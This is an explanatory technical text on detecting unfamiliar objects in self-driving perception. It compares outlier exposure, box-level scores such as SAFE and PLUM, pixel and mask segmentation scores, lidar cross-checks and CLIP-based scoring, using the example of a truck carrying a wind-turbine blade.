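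Generated images can show things that no camera has filmed. In an early automotive example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to produce realistic images for which the classifier gave every class nearly equal probability. They trained the classifier to give every class equal probability on these images, as in outlier exposure. One of their datasets, nuScenes, has separate classes for truck and trailer. An image on the boundary between those two classes could look like an articulated lorry, for which the classifier's confidence should be high.

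*Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SyncOOD, a method that gives engineers more control over the content of the training examples. A language model suggests objects that resemble a known class in size and use but belong to no known class. For "person", the suggestions include mannequins and scarecrows. An image generator then paints one of these objects over a real object in a training image. Another model redraws the bounding box, and a filter keeps the new objects whose features are similar, but not too similar, to those of the original.

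Keeping the original scene proved important. With a general object dataset as the familiar data, FPR95 on photographs from the COCO collection was 36.4% with edited scenes and 52.0% with generated pictures of single objects. Liu and colleagues found that even small changes to the background could alter an object's features, so a detector can learn to react to the wrong part of the picture. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) warns of a similar risk when objects are cut out of one image and pasted into another, because models may learn the unnatural relationship between object and background. It uses an image generator to make the two fit together.

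SyncOOD as designed would not produce the blade truck. Its language model must avoid known classes, and a truck carrying a blade is still a truck. The generator also paints inside the original object's box, so a 65-metre vehicle would have to fit into the space of an ordinary truck, and the method discards objects whose size differs too much from the original. Engineers would have to ask for trucks with unusual loads and edit a much larger part of the road. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) paints objects onto free road as well as over existing objects, but its list of objects to add consists of household items, animals and miscellaneous objects.

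For new classes, training with outliers improves detection substantially. On BDD100K, with COCO photographs as the unfamiliar data, FPR95 was 80.9% for MSP, 44.3% for VOS and 22.7% for SyncOOD. Li and colleagues criticise the whole approach, but in their 2025 tests, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look very different from the natural photographs the team used as outliers. Engineers who know that their cars will encounter deer, carts and road rollers have good reason to train on them.

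### Doubt about a truck the system had right

Unusual trucks are a harder case because they have a correct label. Before outlier exposure, the system labels the blade truck "truck" with 99% confidence. If training then makes the system assign 25% to each of the four classes, the detector raises an alarm, but "truck" no longer scores higher than the other classes, so a tiny difference in the image could make the output "bus".

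Ordinary trucks can suffer as well. Suppose the network cannot tell the outlier trucks from ordinary ones, and their shared features are equally common in both sets of images. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the truck probability is

(1 + 0.5 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.5) = 75%

and each of the other three classes gets 8.3%. "Truck" still has the highest probability, but it leads by only 2.2 in the logits, where the ordinary truck used to lead by 5. Fog that cuts the lead by 3 would have left the label unchanged before; now it changes it.

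Li and colleagues measured a loss of this kind. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on corrupted images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by over 10%, and also reduced it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

The second result seems to conflict with the original study, in which Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight λ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible. Both teams set λ to 0.5, but Li and colleagues used a different outlier set and trained with outliers for 100 passes through the data, compared with 10 passes of fine-tuning in the original study. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. An engineer can therefore hope to keep accuracy on ordinary images, but may lose accuracy on unusual ones.

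*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) proves that, for detectors based on MSP, the aim of detecting new classes conflicts with generalising to changed images of known ones. When the two are similar, training that lowers confidence on one also affects the other. For example, a road roller on a low-loader and a blade on a low-loader have the same type of trailer, so training the network to be less confident about the first could easily make it less confident about the second.

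*AOE* (2026) suggests that equal probabilities are too strict a target. It replaces them with softer targets based on temperature scaling and proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable finite temperature preserves more of the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images. With the blade truck's logits, a temperature of 10 gives the correct label, truck, 38%, while an infinite temperature gives every class 25%. However, 38% is still very low for a truck the system used to recognise.

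SyncOOD avoids this problem by training only a small add-on network that reads the detector's features. The detector does not change, so it can still output "truck" while the add-on flags the object. But the add-on cannot use information missing from those features. VOS does change the detector, and on BDD100K its mean average precision was 31.3%, compared with 31.2% for the standard version. This is reassuring for familiar road scenes, but the large drop Li and colleagues found was on changed images.

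Even a separate flag can be unwelcome if the system handles the truck correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for rejecting changed images of known classes when they fall outside the conditions in which the model is reliable. That standard would justify a flag for output B but not for output A.

### Adding unusual trailers as trucks

If the engineers can get pictures of blade transports, they should usually label them "truck", draw the box around the whole combination and add them to the ordinary training data. Outlier training can at best produce an alarm, while a correctly labelled example teaches the system what the vehicle is and where it ends. The engineers should not also use the same pictures as outliers, because the two parts of the loss would then conflict, as in the 75% example.

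Finding enough examples is the main difficulty. Suppose a fleet has recorded ten million trucks, 100 of which are blade transports. If annotators check 10,000 trucks at random, they will find 0.1 blade transports on average. If a search method ranks the trucks by rarity and puts half of the blade transports among the top 10,000, annotators who check those 10,000 will find 50.

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) describes such a search for objects that are rare within a known class, including "vehicles with irregular geometries". The method estimates how common an object's features are and selects rare objects for labelling. Adding them to the training data improved performance on rare objects by 30.97%, according to the paper. Novelty detection is easier in this setting because a false alarm takes an annotator a few seconds to dismiss and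 cannot make a car brake.

A search that relies on the detector's features can still miss a truck carrying a turbine blade if those features match an ordinary truck's. *VLMine* (2024) uses a separate model trained on images and text to describe what the fleet's cameras recorded, then looks for uncommon keywords. "Wind-turbine blade" would be a useful keyword even if the car's own system detected only a truck.

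New training examples will help most with vehicles that are difficult for the same reason as the examples. Fifty blade transports might teach the system that a trailer can extend far behind the cab, which would also help with bridge girders. They would help less with a wide house section or a towed pickup facing backwards, and not at all with a deer. Engineers who add blade transports to the training data should also recompute the detector's means and covariances, so that it accepts these trucks as familiar. The system will still need the detector to flag loads unlike anything in the training data.

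## Finding unfamiliar objects within a road scene

A single familiarity score for a whole image can hide one strange vehicle among many ordinary ones. Suppose a motorway image shows twenty ordinary vehicles that score 0.9 each and the blade truck, which scores 0.1. If the detector averages these scores, the image gets 0.86, which makes it seem more familiar than an image of 21 ordinary vehicles in light fog that score 0.85 each.

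Engineers score parts of the image separately for unfamiliarity. An object detector already draws boxes, so scoring each box takes little extra computation. Scoring every pixel takes more, but it can also find objects that the detector didn't draw a box around.

### Features from inside the box

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) identifies four places in an existing detector's ResNet-50 that react strongly to unfamiliar objects. Each combines a residual connection with batch normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, so differences between two images are less likely to disappear as they pass through the network. Batch normalisation rescales each feature by its average and spread in the training data. If a feature averaged 2 in training with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 5 from an unfamiliar object becomes (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6, far outside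 the usual range.

SAFE collects the features inside a box at all four places and feeds them to a small added network, whose output is the OOD score. That network needs unfamiliar examples to train on, and Wilson and colleagues make them by altering the training images:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the detector's loss, so each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction increases the detector's error. The added network learns to tell objects in clean images from the same objects in altered images, while the detector stays unchanged.

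The choice of layers made a large difference. When the familiar data was PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and the unfamiliar data was photographs from OpenImages, FPR95 was 20.1% with the four chosen layers, 26.7% with all 60, and 66.1% with 16 layers chosen at random from the others.

SAFE can detect a strange load on a trailer only if the load disturbs the same features that pixel noise does. The evidence for this is weaker when COCO photographs are the unfamiliar data. SAFE's FPR95 was then 47.4%, about the same as for VOS, the method that trains on virtual outliers, but its AUROC was lower, at 80.3% compared with 88.7%.

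### Comparing a box with similar boxes

Familiar objects can also have unusual features because of how they appear in the image. A distant car covers few pixels, and a car at the edge of the frame may show only its bonnet. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, allow for this with a score called PLUM, which needs no training and no unfamiliar images. It has five steps:

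1. Take the output of the last stage of the backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into general features. Lay a 7 × 7 grid over the box and average the features of its 49 cells. With ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 features.
2. Divide the features by their length, as in Mahalanobis++.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis score, the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean.
4. Fit a line that predicts this score from the logarithm of the box's area, using familiar boxes of similar size and border contact, and subtract the prediction.
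5. Rank the result among n other familiar boxes of the same kind:

u = (1 + number of those boxes that score no higher) / (n + 1)

If 11 of 999 familiar boxes score no higher than the blade truck, u is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is below the 5% alarm level, so PLUM flags the truck. The rank u is a conformal p-value, so the false-alarm rate is at most the alarm level if the reference boxes are representative of new familiar ones.

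PLUM sorts boxes into four sizes by area and splits each size by whether the box touches the image border, which makes eight groups. The limits between sizes are the areas of squares 112, 224 and 448 pixels wide. A box of 1,100 by 130 pixels around the blade truck has about the same area as a square 378 pixels wide, so it falls into the second-largest size. The box's long, thin shape doesn't affect the grouping, so PLUM would rank the truck among cars and vans close to the camera.

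Lee and colleagues show why the grouping matters with an example in which half the boxes are small and half are large. The distance from the training data averages 10 for familiar small boxes and 0 for familiar large ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar boxes of either size lie 2 farther out on average. Within each size, a random unfamiliar box lies farther out than a random familiar one 92% of the time. When the sizes are mixed, a large unfamiliar box, at a distance of about 2, looks more familiar than almost any small familiar box. The AUROC of the mixture is the average over the four pairings of sizes, (92 + 92 + 100 + 0)/4 = 71%.

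Real road images show the same problem. On the driving dataset BDD100K, Lee and colleagues set the alarm level to 5% and ranked each box against all familiar boxes together. The false-alarm rate was 0% in one group and 36.6% in another. Ranking by size alone still left one group at 36.2%, because boxes at the border needed separate treatment. With the full method, the rate in every group was between 2.6% and 5.8%.

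Some groups contain very few reference boxes. In the BDD100K test, the group of largest boxes had only 68 references away from the image border and 97 at the border. The lowest possible rank among 68 references is 1/69, or 1.4%, so at an alarm level of 1% PLUM could never flag a large box away from the border. The largest boxes tend to contain the nearest vehicles, where a missed alarm leaves the least time to react. Lee and colleagues drew their references from 10,000 images, but engineers with a fleet's recordings could use many more.

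### Where the evidence disappears

The choice of layer matters as much as the grouping. After the backbone, a detector has layers whose only purpose is to find the known classes and place boxes around them. Lee and colleagues call the point where these layers begin the task boundary. They applied the PLUM distance and ranking at several layers of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, with BDD100K as the familiar data. The figures are averages over COCO and OpenImages as the unfamiliar data:

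| Layer | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, next-to-last stage | 94.9% | 30.0% |
| Backbone, last stage | 96.3% | 19.1% |
| Box head, first layer | 88.2% | 62.0% |
| Box head, second layer | 86.6% | 70.2% |
| Logits | 84.1% | 55.2% |

Suppose the backbone computes three features, for cabs, wheels and long curved surfaces. An ordinary truck has values of 4, 3 and 0, and the blade truck has 4, 3 and 5. If the next layer detects trucks by adding twice the cab feature to the wheel feature, both vehicles get 11. The equal scores are correct, since both are trucks, but no distance computed after that layer can distinguish the two.

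In practice the loss is less complete. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier trained on a later layer could still detect unfamiliar inputs. A distance measure does this less well because irrelevant features add variation. The backbone can also lose information, since training the detector adjusts it for the known classes too. If the box head's features fail the oracle test described earlier, engineers should repeat the test on the backbone's last stage before looking for another network.

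### How well box scores work

With BDD100K as the familiar data and COCO photographs that contain none of its classes as the unfamiliar data, Lee and colleagues measured:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.77% | 75.85% |
| Energy | 60.03% | 77.47% |
| VOS | 45.88% | 86.50% |
| kNN | 42.53% | 90.11% |
| SAFE | 23.85% | 92.02% |
| PLUM | 24.35% | 95.07% |

PLUM ranks objects best overall, while SAFE has a slightly lower FPR95. SAFE's result is less certain, because Wilson and colleagues' own FPR95 averaged 32.56% over five training runs with the same type of backbone, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. PLUM's FPR95 is not the lowest published, since SyncOOD, which trains on generated objects, reached 22.7% on the same pair of datasets in its own team's tests. PLUM's main advantage is that engineers can add it to a finished detector without generating or collecting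 any outliers.

These scores may partly reflect the photographs instead of the objects, because the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections. To check, Lee and colleagues placed boxes of the same sizes on background away from any detected object. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 50% on these boxes. On BDD100K, PLUM stayed within 6 points of 50%. With PASCAL-VOC as the familiar data and OpenImages as the unfamiliar data, it reached 73.5%, so part of its success there came from differences between the image collections.

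SAFE did much worse on this check. Its AUROC on BDD100K background boxes was about 43 points away from 50, so it could nearly tell the two collections apart using boxes that contained no object. This fits SAFE's training, because a network trained to detect tiny pixel changes may also detect differences in cameras and image compression. Lee and colleagues chose the check and PLUM is their own method, but the result is a good reason not to expect SAFE to match its benchmark figures on images from a single fleet.

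Border contact can give a similar false advantage. With Deformable DETR, another detector design, 31.7% of the boxes on COCO images touched the image border, compared with 2.7% on BDD100K images. With PLUM's grouping, which removes border contact as evidence, AUROC averaged over the two unfamiliar collections fell from 95.8% to 94.4%. That loss is worth accepting, because a car is not unfamiliar just because it enters the frame from the side.

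PLUM can also miss an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a known class. It accepted as familiar a zebra that Faster R-CNN had labelled "horse". It did flag a giraffe that the detector had labelled "horse" with 96% confidence, giving it a rank of 0.2%, well below the alarm level. A blade truck probably resembles ordinary trucks at least as closely as a zebra resembles a horse, particularly if the cab takes up much of the bounding box. Lee and colleagues tested only new classes, so their results do not show how often PLUM would flag an unusual truck.

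### Objects without a box

PLUM and SAFE can score an object only if the detector has drawn a box around it. In the BDD100K test, Lee and colleagues scored only boxes whose confidence exceeded about 40%, so the results leave out any object the detector missed. Suppose 100 unfamiliar objects appear on the road and the detector draws confident boxes around 60. With an FPR95 of 24.35%, PLUM would flag about 45 of those and pass about 15. The 40 objects without a box would also go unflagged, for a total of about 55 out of 100.

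Lowering the confidence threshold would produce more boxes. Some would be around objects the detector nearly missed, but others would be around shadows and patches of road, so false alarms would be more likely.

Output B, the box around the cab alone, is a harder case because the detector did draw a confident box. PLUM averages the features inside that box, where everything looks like a truck. Lee and colleagues tested PLUM on badly placed boxes by randomly shifting the edges until the new boxes overlapped the old ones by 64% on average. AUROC fell by at most 0.6 points. This stability is useful when boxes are slightly off, but it also means PLUM hardly reacts to a poor fit. The trailer may slightly affect the score, because each backbone feature also depends on pixels outside the box.

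### Scoring every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or sky to every pixel. OOD segmentation also gives every pixel an OOD score, so it does not depend on bounding boxes. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) defines the result as a map with the same height and width as the image. A high score in this map means unfamiliar, the reverse of the scores used so far.

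The earliest methods applied MSP or the maximum logit to each pixel separately. These methods work poorly at the borders between regions. A pixel on the edge of a truck may contain some truck and some sky, so the network gives each class a probability of about 50%. The low MSP then produces a thin outline of false alarms around an ordinary truck.

*From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes a method called Standardized Max Logits. Because some classes usually have higher logits than others, the method takes each pixel's maximum logit, subtracts the average for the predicted class, and divides by that class's standard deviation. If the maximum logit averages 12 for road with a standard deviation of 1, and 7 for truck with a standard deviation of 2, a maximum logit of 8 is very low for road but ordinary for truck. The method then suppresses the scores along borders and smooths the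 rest. Smoothing can erase real but thin details, such as a rope or the tip of a blade.

Another approach reconstructs the image from the predicted class map and compares it with the original. If the network labels a sofa on the carriageway "road", the reconstruction shows bare road where the photograph shows a sofa. But a reconstructed car may also differ from the real one in colour or brightness, which causes false alarms unless the comparison ignores such details. Shoeb and colleagues add that the extra steps make these methods slow, which is a serious drawback in a moving car.

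Both approaches often produce fragments instead of whole objects. Zhao and colleagues point out that a driving system needs to identify objects, and a map that marks half of an object's pixels as familiar and half as unfamiliar is little help.

Newer methods therefore score masks, which are regions that the network proposes as a unit. Mask2Former, a widely used segmentation network, produces N masks. Mask i has a value m_i between 0 and 1 at each pixel, for how strongly the pixel belongs to it, and a probability p_i(k) for each class k. The support for class k at a pixel is

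q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) · m_i

RbA, a score built on Mask2Former, adds up the support from all K known classes, after a function that limits how much any one class can contribute:

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k)

For a pixel on an ordinary car, one mask might have m = 0.95 and p(car) = 0.98. The support for car is then 0.93 and RbA is −0.73. For a pixel on a sofa that no mask covers well, the support might be 0.06 for road and 0.04 for car, which gives an RbA of −0.10. The sofa scores higher because no class has much support there. A pixel split equally between two classes still has high total support, so RbA should be less prone to false alarms at borders than MSP.

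### Results on the road benchmarks

SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC) is a standard benchmark for these methods. Its anomaly track has 100 test images with strange objects anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 test images, and methods are scored only on what is on the road surface. LostAndFound-NoKnown, a cleaned-up version of an older dataset, has 1,043 test images of small objects on roads. In all three, an object is unfamiliar if it falls outside the 19 known classes from Cityscapes.

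Segmentation researchers treat unfamiliar pixels as positive, so their FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. This is Dietterich's measure, which differs from the FPR95 of the box scores.

Because unfamiliar pixels are rare, most flagged pixels can be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a sofa covers 2,000 pixels on a road of 1 million, and a method detects 95% of them, or 1,900. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method also flags 10,000 pixels of road, so its precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to the sofa, is only 16%. With a rate of 0.08%, it flags 800 pixels of road and precision rises to 70%. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over different levels of detection.

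A third metric, F1, is based on counts of objects. If a scene contains ten unfamiliar objects and a method flags 14 regions, six of which match an object, the method has flagged eight false regions and missed four objects, so F1 is 2 × 6/(2 × 6 + 8 + 4) = 50%. The benchmark averages F1 over increasingly strict requirements for how much a region and an object must overlap to match.

Shoeb and colleagues compared 25 entries on the SMIYC obstacle track and 16 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Some of their results:

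| Method | SMIYC obstacle: AUPRC | False-alarm rate | F1 | LostAndFound: AUPRC | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 15.7% | 16.6% | 6.3% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 10.3% |
| RbA | 95.1% | 0.08% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 22.6% | 59.3% |
| UEM | 94.4% | 0.10% | 43.3% | 81.0% | 1.5% | 46.5% |
| PixOOD | 88.9% | 0.30% | 50.8% | 85.1% | 4.5% | 44.4% |
| LR | 92.0% | 0.20% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 100% | 72.6% |

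RbA had the best pixel scores on SMIYC, but its false-alarm rate was nearly 300 times as high on LostAndFound. UEM, which adds a separate module for unfamiliar pixels, had the lowest false-alarm rate on LostAndFound but found whole objects less reliably than RbA. A method chosen for its results on one of these test sets could easily do worse than expected on the other.

RbA also depends on training with outliers. Without them, its AUPRC on SMIYC fell to 87.9% and its false-alarm rate rose to 3.3%. But training with outliers lowered its accuracy on the known classes by 2.5 points in Shoeb and colleagues' experiments. PixOOD uses no outliers and compares features of small image patches with those of the known classes, much as the distance scores do for whole images.

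Another benchmark, *Fishyscapes* (2019), has a Static test set, made by pasting objects onto Cityscapes images, and a Lost & Found test set of photographs showing real road hazards. Shoeb and colleagues left the benchmark out of their comparison because the pasted objects resemble those that many methods train on.

More recent methods use models trained on images and text, and have improved results on real hazards. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised AUPRC to 69.5%, from 46.0% for the method it builds on. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 75.0% on the same set, and an AUPRC of 92.8% with a false-alarm rate of 2.9% on the SMIYC anomaly track. The Static set is easier, and the first paper reports an AUROC of 98.7% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3% on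 it. These figures come from the public validation images, which researchers can consult while developing a method, so they may be better than results on the hidden test images.

### Distant objects

Small objects are easy to miss in images, and missing them barely affects pixel-based metrics. If one unfamiliar object covers 100,000 pixels and another covers 400, a method that finds only the large one has found 99.6% of the unfamiliar pixels. F1 counts both objects equally, but the SMIYC benchmark discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. Shoeb and colleagues object that this hides a method's ability to find small debris and leaves tiny false alarms scattered over the road unpenalized.

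An object may not be visible at all if the image resolution is too low. Suppose a half-metre box lies 100 metres ahead and covers 10 by 10 pixels in an image 1,792 pixels wide. If engineers shrink the image to 640 pixels wide to save computation, the box covers less than 4 by 4 pixels.

Processing images at higher resolution takes longer, and the strongest methods are already slow. RbA's network has about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car. One compromise is to process only the part of the image around the road ahead at full resolution, since distant hazards in the car's path appear there. On a bend, that part has to follow the curve of the road.

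The blade truck is large enough to avoid most of these problems. With the same camera, a trailer 3 metres wide would appear 60 pixels wide at 100 metres. But the tip of the blade may be only a few pixels thick, and if it points towards the following car, the car would hit it first.

### A trailer joined to a known cab

Mask-based scores for the blade truck could vary greatly depending on where the network draws its masks. If the truck mask covers the blade with m = 0.9 and p(truck) = 0.95, RbA is −0.69 on the blade's pixels, close to the score of an ordinary car, so the detector accepts the whole vehicle. This is good if the rest of the system uses the mask, because the mask shows the truck's full outline.

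If the truck mask ends behind the cab and no other mask covers the blade, the blade's pixels score around −0.15 and the detector flags them. This is also useful because output B leaves that region out. Engineers could join a flagged region to a neighbouring vehicle if the two keep moving together.

The dangerous outcome is a confident but wrong mask. The model could mistake a long, pale blade for a wall or part of a building, both known classes in Cityscapes. The blade's pixels would then have strong support and a low OOD score, and the truck's outline would still stop at the cab.

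The benchmarks offer little evidence about which of these outcomes is most likely. Their typical unfamiliar objects are animals, tyres and lost cargo, which are separate from any known vehicle. Shoeb and colleagues classify "an atypical type of vehicle" as an anomaly within the known distribution and restrict the term OOD to new classes. They also note that current datasets have too few scenes in which one object partly hides another. The obstacle track scores only the road region, so it would leave out any part of a blade that sticks out over the verge.

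Cityscapes annotators mark trailers separately, but "trailer" is not one of the 19 known classes, so a network trained on those classes never learns to label them. It may label an ordinary trailer "truck" or leave part of it without a label. Engineers should therefore measure the scores on ordinary trailers first, because if those already trigger alarms, an alarm on the blade truck is not evidence that its load is unfamiliar.

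### Finding objects without naming them

A network can also learn to outline objects without classifying them. PLUM or another box score can then be used to score these class-agnostic proposals when the ordinary detector has drawn no box. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, CSL, a segmentation method of this kind that was not trained on outliers, reached an AUPRC of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on the SMIYC obstacle track.

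The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines only what a prompt points to, such as the object at a given position in the image. LR, which uses SAM's features, had the highest F1 on both test sets in the table above, probably because SAM's masks follow whole objects. But an object that no prompt points to gets no mask, which could explain LR's false-alarm rate of 100% on LostAndFound. That rate is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar pixels. If more than 5% of them have no mask and get the lowest possible score, the threshold has to be so low that the method flags every pixel.

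Some methods take SAM's prompts from another OOD detector. SAM then merges fragments and removes some false alarms, but it cannot recover an object that the first detector missed. Prompting SAM at regular intervals across the image would avoid this, but it would produce many more masks to score, including masks of billboards, road markings and shadows.

Class-agnostic methods also have to determine what counts as one object. For the blade truck, reasonable masks could cover the cab, the trailer, the blade or the whole combination. A mask around the blade alone would probably give the clearest OOD score, since the blade's features would not be mixed with those of the cab or wheels. However, the planner needs the outline of the whole combination.

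Engineers can detect obstacles by modelling the road instead of the objects. JSRNet, for example, learns to reconstruct the appearance of road surfaces, and anything it reconstructs badly may be an obstacle. A planner can use this as an alarm without knowing whether the obstacle is unfamiliar, because a patch that is neither clear road nor inside a known object's outline may be unsafe to drive through. The alarm would have suited the semitrailer at Williston, if the camera could distinguish the trailer from the background. It also suits output B, where the trailer covers road that the system would otherwise treat as free. Unusual road surfaces, such as fresh asphalt or wet leaves, would cause false alarms.

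### Checking the camera against lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* describes lidar as promising for detecting unfamiliar objects because it produces detailed 3D points and works well despite changes in lighting. A pale trailer against a bright sky may have little contrast in a photograph, but it still reflects laser pulses.

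Lidar detectors that classify objects have the same difficulty with unknown classes as camera detectors. *ALOOD* (2026) adds an OOD score to CenterPoint, a lidar object detector, and tests the score on nuScenes with nine classes that the detector did not learn. Objects that CenterPoint fails to detect get no score.

A check between the two sensors can avoid this by using the lidar points without classifying them:

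1. Remove the points that lie on the road surface.
2. Remove the points that fall inside the boxes of the vision system, placed at their estimated distances.
3. Group the remaining points in the car's path into clusters.
4. Raise an alarm if a cluster persists over several frames.

For output B, the points from the 58 metres of trailer and blade lie outside every box, so they remain after step 2. The check needs no training images of blades, and it would work just as well for an ordinary van that the camera missed.

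The range of lidar detection depends on how densely the laser pulses cover the scene. If neighbouring pulses are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, a half-metre box reflects about eight pulses at 50 metres but only about two at 100 metres. Two reflections are hard to distinguish from spray or dust. The blade truck reflects far more pulses, although a thin blade tip pointing at the car may reflect only a few.

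Evidence for such checks on unfamiliar objects is still limited. Shoeb and colleagues list datasets that combine camera, lidar and radar among the field's next needs. Without them, engineers would have to use their own recordings, where they can delete the vision system's boxes for some trucks and count how many of those trucks the check recovers from the lidar points.

Tests should include loads that overhang the trailer, such as wind turbine blades. The tip of a blade can be several metres above the road with nothing beneath it, like a sign or a bridge. If the software discards high points to avoid braking for bridges, it will discard the blade tip too. It can keep the tip by tracking high points over time, because a bridge stays still while the blade moves with the truck.

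## Using vision-language models to recognise the unusual

Lidar points can show that something long fills the lane, but not that it is a wind-turbine blade. A vision-language model can often identify the blade. It learns from images paired with text, mostly from the web, to match images with descriptions or answer questions about the image. The web has many photographs of blade transports, so the model's training data probably includes some, even though the training data for the car's own vision system does not.

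### From "unseen" to "unlisted"

Engineers can search the car's training images for blade transports, but usually not the training data of a web-scale model. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that most developers don't release this data. They also argue that web text has no fixed list of classes, so "a class absent from training" no longer works as a definition of OOD. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) describes a significant shift in how researchers define the task.

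A more practical test is whether an object matches a name on the list of things the car is meant to handle. Engineers can write that list without knowing what the web-scale model was trained on, but whether the blade truck matches depends on the wording. It matches "truck" but not "truck up to 20 metres long", and matching an image to a length is much harder than matching it to a noun.

Training on photographs of blade transports also doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise one from the car. Lin and colleagues explain that these models learn mostly about the main subject of each picture, and less about background objects and unusual forms of common objects. A news photographer would fill the frame with the blade truck, but the car's camera might show it as a pale strip far ahead on an ordinary motorway.

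### Comparing an image with class names

Many of these detectors use CLIP, a model from OpenAI with one network for images and another for text. Training places related images and texts close together in a shared feature space (*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, 2025). Engineers can then measure how well an image fits a text by taking the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors.

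Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced an OOD score based on CLIP called maximum concept matching (MCM). It has three steps:

1. Write a short text for each known class, such as "a photo of a truck", and compute its features.
2. Compute the features of the image and their cosine similarity s_k to the text for each class k.
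3. Apply softmax with a temperature τ and take the highest value:

MCM = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

This method computes the maximum softmax probability from text similarities instead of logits. Its main advantage is that engineers can add a class by typing its name, without collecting or labelling any images.

MCM also has the same weakness as the maximum softmax probability. For example, an image of a deer might have similarities of 0.12 to "car", 0.13 to "truck", 0.12 to "bus" and 0.17 to "pedestrian" (illustrative values). All four are low, but softmax with τ = 0.01 gives "pedestrian" a probability of 97%.

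The obvious alternative is to skip softmax and use the highest similarity, but a derivation by Lin and colleagues shows a problem with that. If contrastive training, the method used for CLIP, worked perfectly, the similarity between image x and text c would satisfy

s(x, c)/τ = log [p(c | x) / p(c)] + b(x)

where p(c | x) is the probability of the text given the image, p(c) is how common the text is overall, and b(x) depends only on the image. A similarity of 0.20 could therefore be a good match for one image and a poor match for another. Softmax cancels b(x), which makes images comparable, but it also discards the evidence that no name on the list fits.

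MCM's results on detected objects vary widely. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) tests MCM on image crops around boxes from Deformable DETR and reports an AUROC of 83.2% with PASCAL-VOC as the familiar data and COCO photographs as the unfamiliar data. With BDD100K as the familiar data, AUROC was only 55.8%, and FPR95 was 95.6%. A Mahalanobis score on crops reached an AUROC of 90.7% on the same pair, so the crops contained useful evidence.

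One likely reason is that many road objects are small and blurred. Another is that BDD100K has closely related classes, such as "pedestrian" and "rider", which split the softmax probability between them. *RUNA* (2025) adds that most pretrained models represent whole images, which makes it harder to judge a single object in a scene.

### Naming what the car does not expect

Engineers can make "none of these" possible by adding names of things that are not on the car's list. The score is then the share of the softmax total that goes to expected names:

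score = Σ_expected exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_all exp(s_j/τ)

Here are the similarities for an ordinary truck and the blade truck, with one added name and τ = 0.01:

| Text | Ordinary truck | Blade truck |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Truck | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Bus | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Pedestrian | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Truck carrying an oversized load | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **MCM with the first four names** | 99.7% | 99.7% |
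| **Score with the added name** | 95% | 5% |

The two trucks are indistinguishable with the original four names. Adding a fifth name separates them clearly, although "truck" fits the blade truck almost as well as before.

The formula from Lin and colleagues explains why a specific description can score higher than a general one that is also true. Suppose "a truck" makes up 10% of captions for pictures like this one and 1% of all captions, so its ratio is 10. If "a truck carrying a wind-turbine blade" makes up 5% of captions for such pictures but only 0.001% of all captions, its ratio is 5,000. A perfectly trained model would give it 500 times as much weight. Real models only approximate this, and they have few examples of rare phrases to learn from.

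The result also depends on the wording. "Oversized load" is the usual phrase on American warning signs, while British authorities write "abnormal load". If the British wording had a similarity of only 0.26 to the blade truck, the score would rise from 5% to 73%, and the detector might accept the truck.

A longer list covers more objects but also takes probability away from familiar ones. If engineers added 1,000 irrelevant names, each with a similarity of 0.20 to the ordinary truck, those names would together take about 25% of the total probability. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* identifies two further weaknesses of fixed lists: they cover the space of possible objects sparsely, and they don't change when the images do.

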